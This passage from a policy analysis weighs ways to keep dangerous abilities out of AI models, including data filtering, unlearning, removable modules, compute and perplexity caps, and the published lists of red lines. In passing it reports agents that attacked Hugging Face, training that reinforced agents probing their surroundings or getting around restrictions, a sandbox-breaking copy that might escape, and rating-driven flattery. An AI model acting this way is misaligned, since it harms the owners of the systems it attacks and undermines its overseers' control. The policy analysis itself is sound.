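The researchers also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a poor filter. They tested six ways of detecting harmful text, using sample documents written by language models. The most accurate used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they had it double-check only the documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, filtering the data this way slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial samples.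 A signatory to an agreement could therefore run a classifier with excellent test results and still fail to remove the knowledge.

This is also the only experiment discussed here that covers chemical weapons, and its main result combines them with the other kinds of weapons. Much of the case for filtering in chemistry therefore rests on chemistry's similarity to biology.

### Filtering compared with removal after training

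Developers can also train a model on everything, then adjust its weights to disrupt its handling of the unwanted subject, which researchers call unlearning. This is cheaper because they don't have to train the model again. Unlearned models often show less knowledge of the subject than filtered ones at first. In most experiments, however, fine-tuning restores that knowledge sooner in unlearned models than in filtered ones, which suggests that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge.

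How much filtering outperforms unlearning depends on the experiment. Rathi and Radford found that their largest token-filtered models needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as unlearned models to match an unfiltered model. For document filtering, which most developers would find easiest to adopt, the ratio was only 1.5.

Two further experiments measured how many tokens on the excluded subject a model needed to train on before it could predict text about that subject as well as an unfiltered model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages and also applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered.

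| Experiment | Parameters | Excluded subject | Fine-tuning needed after filtering | Fine-tuning needed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to threats | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens | Less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens (with filtering) |

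The results for filtering differ by a factor of about 3,000, and much of the difference may come from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model might get better at predicting these articles by learning their style and vocabulary before it learned many facts. Even so, 100,000 tokens is less than 0.001% of that model's pretraining data. A drafter relying on "tamper resistance" would have to specify the test, because the same filtered model could pass one and fail another.

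Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method. While training a model on filtered data, they regularly paused to train it to predict some of the removed medical documents less accurately. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the fine-tuning needed to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as after filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. The advantage was less lasting on medical questions. By the end of a longer round of fine-tuning, the model answered them about as well as one trained with token filtering.

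Their method requires the developer to keep the dangerous documents and train on them, although the purpose is to make the model worse at the subject. An agreement that simply banned training on such documents would therefore prohibit what may be a better safeguard than filtering.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on labelling billions of documents, and some of the labels will always be wrong. Shilov and colleagues note that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology but that only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. They propose instead that the developer train on all the data but let documents labelled as dangerous change only a small, reserved part of the network. After training, the developer sets the weights in that part to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge.

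The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, even unlabelled documents on the subject mostly change that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method resisted fine-tuning as well as a strict filter did, but it slowed general learning by about 6 percent.

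Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a network several removable modules, including one each for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject when the labels were complete, but worked much better when half of them were missing. With modules, the model was still as skilled in the removed subject as an ordinary model after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering, so even the better method left the model with considerable skill.

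With this method, one training run can serve many kinds of customers. A company could switch on virology knowledge for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. With filtering, Roland and colleagues would have had to train five separate models to offer the same five combinations.

Storing specialist knowledge in a removable module is a problem for an agreement on non-development, because the developer still trains the capability and a thief who copies the complete weights gets the module too. The method restricts deployment, though more strongly than refusal training does, because the public version lacks most of the knowledge. An open-weight developer could delete the modules before publishing, which would protect against misuse of the published copy, but rival signatories would still have to trust that the developer had not kept the complete version.

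### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind released in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. As a result, the model handled these viruses poorly, but it remained useful for other biology. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model.

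It is easier to define which genetic sequences to exclude than which text, because a sequence database records the organism each entry comes from. Nobody has to judge whether a paragraph about vaccines is dangerous. But if outsiders can get the excluded sequences elsewhere, the exclusion mainly means they have to train the model further themselves.

### Whether the results hold for frontier models

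The largest filtered models with published tests of tampering have a few billion parameters, and the leading open models are dozens of times larger. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

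This is probably because a small model learns mostly general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns the details of a subject, which it can only get from documents about that subject.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less consistent. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size on the same half a million tokens about the removed subject, and the larger models recovered a smaller share of what they had missed. Glarou and Jaggi found that the amount of fine-tuning needed for a full recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as their filtered models grew ninefold. A frontier model might therefore lose more from filtering and still regain it from a small amount of text.

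Larger models also learn more from each example, which weakens Ben-Moshe's assumption that a filter can miss a moderate amount and still work. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. In that work, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of the documents will fail once the training data is large enough, because the number it misses grows with the data.

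A capable model may also be able to infer a missing fact by reasoning from the chemistry and biology it does know. None of the experiments here tests this properly, because their models are too weak to reason through a hard scientific problem. Roland and colleagues also say they do not know how later training, including reinforcement learning, would affect the separation between modules.

Search is a more immediate problem, since *Deep Ignorance* showed that even a small filtered model can use a passage it is given. The paper adds that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited. That is reasonable for a single fact on a public page, but less convincing for a task that requires finding many scattered papers, understanding them and noticing which ones are wrong, because a frontier model could do much of that work for a novice.

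Filtering therefore protects best where the missing information is hard to find and hard to infer. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, which reports that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost any text.

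### How much the knowledge helps in a laboratory

All these experiments measure what a model knows or how well it predicts text. It is uncertain how well these measurements predict the harm an agreement is meant to prevent, because laboratory work depends on manual skill, equipment and experience as well as facts.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with practical laboratory work in biology. It did not establish a clear benefit, and its results were consistent with anything from no help to a moderate amount. A model that answers difficult written questions may therefore be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory.

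This result weakens the case that the models of that time justified a burdensome agreement. It is much less informative about later models, which are considerably more capable, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, might gain more from a missing piece of specialist knowledge and would find it easier to put that knowledge back into a filtered model.

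## Abilities that come with general skill: hacking, persuasion and AI research

Removing documents about pathogens from a model's training data barely affects its other abilities, because few other tasks need them. But a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of what it needs to break into computers. If an ability can appear without anyone training for it, a developer could keep its promise not to train that ability and still produce a model that has it. This is the most serious objection to agreements about single capabilities.

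### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from general release. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software flaws. It said the ability was a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomous work, and that the improvements that helped the model repair flaws also helped it exploit them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in some of its attempts.

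Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested Meta's models for hacking ability, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that two years earlier, models could manage perhaps half of the first step of an attack. He said they could now carry out every step, though not stealthily.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because repairing software and attacking it begin with the same work. A programmer looking for a security flaw reads the code, works out how it handles unexpected input, and checks whether the suspected flaw is real. An attacker does the same, then writes a program to exploit it. Later steps in an attack, such as finding passwords and moving between machines, resemble a system administrator's work. Avoiding detection has fewer harmless uses, so a developer could perhaps leave it out of training with less loss of useful ability.

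But a model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have had some training in it. A company's standard reinforcement learning probably includes some tasks that resemble hacking, since a computer can score them automatically. Anthropic's statement would be accurate even if Mythos Preview had practised such tasks, as long as the company had not given them more weight than usual. The ability could then have grown because the whole training run was larger. Similarly, a company may credit a mathematical result to a general-purpose model that has had a great deal of training in mathematics. If Mythos Preview did learn to hack from such tasks, a developer could avoid at least part of the ability by leaving them out of training.

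### An experiment that would decide the question

A developer could run a controlled comparison to find out whether a model gets better at hacking without being trained on hacking tasks. It would make two copies of one pretrained model and give the first the usual reinforcement learning. The second would get the same amount of training, but with an ordinary programming task in place of each task that rewards breaking into something. The developer would then test both copies on hacking and software engineering, using the best tools and prompts available, because weak tools can hide an ability.

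| The second copy, compared with the first | Likely explanation | What a ban on hacking tasks would do |
|---|---|---|
| About as good at hacking | The ability comes with general skill | Very little |
| Much worse at hacking, as good at programming | The ability is largely separable | Remove much of the danger at a low price |
| Much worse at both | Programming skill depends on the same tasks | Remove much of the danger, along with useful ability |

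The hard part would be deciding which tasks to replace. Feeding a program malformed input until it crashes, for example, is both a standard way to test software and a common first step in attacking it. A model may also learn to hack from tasks that nobody would label as hacking, if it can score better by getting around its restrictions. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced its agents' habit of probing the systems around them. The developer would therefore need to train both copies in secure environments, or the comparison would mean little.

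The developer could also train the second copy on some hacking tasks and measure how quickly it caught up. If a few days of training closed the gap, anyone with the weights could do the same. The developer should also repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because an ability that depends on training with special tasks in a small model may come with general skill in a larger one.

Models learn about hacking from security text in pretraining as well as from reinforcement learning. To measure how much pretraining contributes, the developer would have to pretrain another model with that text filtered out, which costs far more than copying a finished model. Roland and colleagues built a removable cybersecurity module, but in models of at most 5 billion parameters, which are poor evidence about hacking by frontier models.

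Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model it released soon after announcing Mythos Preview. A lower hacking score than Mythos Preview's would not be enough to show that this worked, because Mythos Preview is the stronger model in general. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the attempt. Anyone citing Opus 4.7 as a precedent for an agreement would need that comparison from Anthropic, including the effect on programming.

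A ban on training models on hacking tasks would also prevent one kind of safety work. A developer might want to train a copy of its model to break out of the company's own sandboxes, then fix the weaknesses it finds and delete the copy. The copy could find weaknesses that a less specialised model would miss. But the developer would be deliberately building the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent, and the copy might escape before the developer fixed anything.

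### What outsiders can add to a model

Even a model that is mediocre at hacking can become dangerous with the right software around it. This software, called a harness, passes instructions to the model, runs the tools it chooses and can coordinate several models at once. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that smaller open models with better harnesses can equal frontier models. His example is Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries of software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a more elaborate harness.

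This weakens the idea that the danger lies only in the largest models. It is less clear that the smaller model was as good at hacking. A complete attack takes more than finding flaws, and a flaw is easier to find again once somebody has announced that it exists, especially if the searchers know which program to examine. A stronger test would give both models the same unfamiliar software and budget, and count the real flaws and false alarms.

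Harnesses, the software built around models, make an agreement harder to word. If the agreement bans an ability only in a model's weights, a company could comply and then sell a harness that supplies much of what is missing. If it covers whole systems, a developer could breach it because of a harness that someone else wrote for its model.

Outsiders can also train the model further. Saxe told ChinaTalk that if he worked at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, he would want to adapt GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to the agency's operations. He expects national militaries to do this eventually. Countries with weaker hacking programmes may gain more from it than those with the best hackers, because the weaker programmes lack skilled operators and could use agents instead of training people for a decade.

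Restoring a model's hacking ability is probably easier than restoring its knowledge of biological weapons. The biology requires rare documents and an expert to check them. For hacking, a computer can create practice networks and determine whether each attack succeeded, so the attempts become training material. The developer's restraint would therefore protect less against a state with a strong open model and enough chips than the filtering experiments in biology might suggest. Amateurs would still have to build the practice networks and pay for the training, which may stop many of them.

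### What defenders would lose

Schneier concludes that attempts at control, including restricted access, export controls and pauses in research, are futile. His main reasons are that most of these measures apply in only one country and that most do not affect models people run on their own computers. An agreement that bound all the leading developers, including those that publish their weights, would partly address these objections. Schneier thinks regulation has to be global but doubts that it can be.

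Schneier's argument about defence is harder to answer. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, it could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies block much cybersecurity work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Under a deployment restriction, a company in that position can at least apply for access, which it could not do if no signatory had trained the ability. Schneier also expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote, so defenders would fall behind if they could not use the newest ones.

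Saxe, who recently co-founded a security company, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. He says defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and on flaws that are already public. He thinks the US government was wrong to delay the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6 over their ability to find flaws. But he concedes in the same interview that nobody can directly observe how criminal gangs use AI. The harm is therefore harder to count than the benefit to defenders, and the balance could change once attackers adopt the same tools.

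How much a ban hurts defenders depends on how long it delays attackers. If comparable open models appear within a few months, defenders lose a head start they could have used to repair their software. If restraint by the leading developers delays attackers by years, defenders face less danger during those years and can use them to improve their software by older methods.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is probably even harder to separate from general skill. It requires knowledge of the facts, clear writing, attention to the other person's worries and answers to their objections. A model needs the same abilities to work as a tutor or a doctor's assistant, so a developer that removed them would lose most of what makes the model useful. Filtering books on rhetoric out of the training data would hardly help, because people argue in almost every kind of text.

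An agreement could still ban training that rewards a model for changing people's minds. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident, because it requires measuring opinions, purchases or donations before and after a conversation. But ordinary training may reward a milder form of persuasion. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and users may give high ratings to answers that flatter them or merely sound convincing.

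The comparison described above for hacking would also work for persuasion, with one copy of a model trained to change opinions and the other trained only to be helpful. If the first copy were much more persuasive, a ban on such training would be worthwhile. If the two were about equally persuasive, restricting training would do little, so the agreement would have to limit how people use persuasive models, for instance in election campaigns.

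### Automated AI research

AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics, and running and interpreting experiments. Developers sell access to models with all of these skills, and they want the models to get better at them.

Models already appear to speed up AI research. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved at certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in earlier years, and estimated that the use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without that help the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes its own recent gains in pretraining mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation,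 although AI helped design its latest models.

A developer could filter papers about AI out of the training data. The model would then have to rediscover known methods, but that might not take long. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. A model that is good at mathematics and programming, and has chips to run experiments on, might find such ideas by trial and error.

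Developers could more easily promise not to use their models for AI research, or promise to keep them off the large clusters that such research needs. Either promise would restrict only deployment, so it would not bind anyone who stole the weights.

### A limit on computing power

If an agreement cannot remove these abilities one at a time, it can limit the general skill they come with by restricting large training runs. The simplest measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose that states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

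A common approximation converts these numbers into models. For each token of training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve the weights. With N parameters and D tokens, the computing power C is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A widely used rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed compute budget is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters trained on D = 20N tokens, the training compute is C ≈ 120 × N², so a developer who knows C can solve for N.

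| Computing power | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | About 9 billion | About 180 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 91 billion | About 1.8 trillion |

Developers often depart from the rule and train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With 10^24 FLOP, they could also train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens. The cap therefore limits the product of parameters and tokens, but sets no maximum model size.

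Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The ban would prohibit training either model again. The proposal sets the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and setting it too high could be catastrophic.

The protection weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. After three years, the same compute would go 27 times as far, so a run at the limit would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, several times what DeepSeek-R1 took.

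That calculation assumes that new methods help small runs as much as large ones, but many help small runs less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A cap would keep developers at a scale where such methods help less, so 27 may be too high. But researchers who could no longer train larger models would have good reason to look for methods that work at the permitted scale.

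Scher and colleagues expect this erosion. Their proposed agreement would let states lower the thresholds later, and would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check.

The proposal bans new training above the line but lets people keep using current AI, so it also would not remove hacking ability that companies have already trained. A count of training operations excludes the computation used to run a model, so someone could get better results from a permitted model by giving it more time to reason or a better harness.

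The drawbacks are large, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge them. The world would forgo beneficial abilities, potentially for decades, AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. They also mention risks of authoritarian misuse and of exposing secrets to inspectors. Safety research would also slow down. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula above, so the researchers would have needed official approval to train it.

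### A limit on perplexity

A cap on computing power restricts what goes into a model, whereas the limit OpenAI proposed in November 2026 is based partly on how good the resulting model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a large body of text, so developers should compare their models by how well they predict.

The measure works as follows. The developer takes text that the model has not seen in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model expected the token and large when it did not. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

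perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a perplexity limit is a promise by developers not to go below a certain value.

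OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss, for thirteen of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table adds the corresponding perplexities to the account of Pachocki's essay in Free Press Journal.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
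| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further new abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

In a METR analysis of these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI would need nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but only about five months at the new one. A limit in that range could therefore soon matter.

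Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. One milestone could be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, took up the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post suggests loosening limits on superintelligence as safety methods and human abilities improve, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if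 a developer broke the limits.

This applies the if-then form of company policies to general ability. It has a practical advantage over a test for hacking because developers already track the loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run before the loss crossed the threshold.

Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in using perplexity to set a limit. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not measure progress made outside pretraining, especially the gains from letting a model reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, because some of the text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, small improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so the exact position of a limit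 will matter more, and it will also be hardest to choose then.

The first weakness comes partly from measuring loss per token. Developers cut text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are fewer but harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 on tokens averaging four bytes and another 1.0 on tokens averaging five. The second looks worse, but both have a loss of 0.2 per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting scores per byte for this reason. Developers would also need to share a test set. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, at a log-perplexity of 0.819, only because MAI-2 uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same data.

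Progress outside pretraining is a deeper problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

It might also have allowed the hacking. Suleyman puts MAI-2's score in the same range as that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents repeated part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI places the arrival of transformative cybersecurity abilities at 0.8, and even a limit set there would have permitted GPT-5.6 Sol if its score is indeed near 0.82.

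Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. He measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The ratio is 52 percent, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

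If this holds for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would slow progress that much. Developers who could no longer lower perplexity would move money and researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed perplexity. His result also weakens another criticism, that OpenAI's figures are misleading because recent models get more training on code. His estimate barely changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead.

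A limit would also reward developers for bad scores. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The model's perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A company might do something subtler, such as excluding code similar to the test's from pretraining and training the model on it later. The agreement would therefore have to specify which version of a model the developer measures and when, and require that the test text be kept secret.

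OpenAI's own history also makes it hard to choose a number. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Drafters therefore could not confidently place a limit just short of automated AI research. They could only decide how much general progress to allow before the next safety milestone, and would have to use the other measurements OpenAI mentions to detect particular dangers.

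The benefits lost to a perplexity limit depend on where it is set. A limit of 0.8 would have prevented OpenAI from pretraining the model behind its recent mathematical results, and a limit of 0.70 would delay abilities whose value nobody can estimate yet. In its November post, OpenAI lists scientific discovery, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of more capable AI, and a limit would slow all of them. The loss would be much smaller than under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because companies could continue to improve their models after pretraining, including at hacking.

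## Writing the red lines: the proposed lists and how to turn one into a rule about training

Most proposals for an international agreement on AI name particular dangers instead of limiting how capable models may become in general. These limits are known as red lines, and several groups have published lists of them since 2024. The lists give a training team little guidance, because nearly every item describes what an AI system must not do or what people must not do with it.

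### The main lists

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. It also says that no system should unduly increase its own power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists asked governments to register large training runs and wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the lines.

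A year later, nine members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a list of nine prohibitions in *AI red lines*. Like the Beijing scientists, they included self-replication, breaking into computers and help with weapons of mass destruction. They added physical attacks on people, posing as a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information and discrimination. In their view, a good red line is clear, applies everywhere, and forbids something that people obviously find unacceptable. They admitted that some of their items fail these tests. For example, whether advice about a weapon is dangerous depends on what the user intends and already knows, and countries define defamation differently.

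The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the non-profits French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched at the UN General Assembly that September. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The appeal does not list any red lines, which probably made it easier to sign. Its organisers offer ten examples separately but do not endorse any of them.

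In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, groups their suggestions into seven areas:

- manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive hacking
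- AI control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

These ideas gained notable support in the discussions, but not everyone agreed on them. The Global Call's organisers say the same six dangers came up independently at all their workshops, and take this as a sign of convergence. But The Future Society helped run both the campaign and the Athens meeting, so the similarity between the two lists is only modest evidence of wider agreement.

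### Where the 2026 deadline stands

By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. Its organisers had also described a smaller success, in which the General Assembly welcomed a set of red lines or a group of willing ministers opened treaty negotiations. None of the autumn's main diplomatic results amounts to either.

Twenty-two political leaders endorsed a call on 21 September for control of the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they want UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not say what the thresholds should be, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The next day, President Trump rejected international control of AI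 in his speech to the General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

On 24 September, a year after the campaign's launch, its organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build ever better AI systems. In November, several companies signed a French initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA thinks the initiative is too weak.

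Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. The latest round ended on 21 November with a plan to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). On his timetable, governments would finish the framework about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

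On 25 November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The resolution favours wider access to AI for developing countries, opposes monopolies and leaves out military uses. The full Assembly will consider it in December, but adopting it would not give the campaign an agreement on red lines.

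### What each item forbids

Whether a red line could prevent leaks depends on what it forbids. A rule about use restricts people who already have the system. Bans on release or deployment are similar, because the developer may still build the system.

A rule about behaviour restricts what the system does, and a developer may be able to comply by training the model to refuse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of requiring systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. A model could meet this requirement and still have the dangerous knowledge in its weights.

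A rule about capability covers what the system must not be able to do, while a rule about training covers what the developer must not do when making it. The table sorts the items on the four lists into these two kinds. A dash means the list has no item of that kind.

| Danger | IDAIS | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples) | The Future Society (Athens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
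| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Behaviour | Use (deployment) | Behaviour |
| Cyberattack | Capability | Behaviour | Use (uncontrolled release) | Use (access to sensitive data and infrastructure) |
| Self-replication | Capability | Behaviour | Capability (development and deployment) | – |
| Self-improvement | Capability | – | Capability (development and deployment) | Training (models that update their own weights) |
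| Deception | Capability | Behaviour (posing as a human) | Use (posing as a human) | Use (deploying models that can hide messages) |
| Manipulation | – | – | Use (deployment) | Use (deployment) |
| Loss of shutdown | – | – | Capability (development) | – |
| Autonomous weapons | – | Behaviour | Use | Use |

Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, IDAIS's red line on weapons of mass destruction concerns how much a system helps people, which depends on both what it can do and what it does.

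Only one of the 24 entries, a suggestion from Athens, names an act of training. It would ban models from updating their own weights while they run, so that they cannot improve faster than people can monitor them. Developers could still use ordinary training to teach a model to hack or design pathogens.

Three more entries, all from the Global Call's examples, forbid developing a system, which would normally include training it. They specify the kind of system to avoid, but not which data or tasks would produce it. IDAIS's four entries on capability have the same gap, and their phrase "able to" is ambiguous. A company could argue that a model is not able to attack anyone if it always refuses or runs only in a locked test environment.

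The differences in wording affect what a company may train. The Global Call's example on hacking prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anthropic controlled the release of Mythos by offering it to a limited number of companies, so it could have complied with this red line while training the ability that worries the campaign.

### What national laws already forbid

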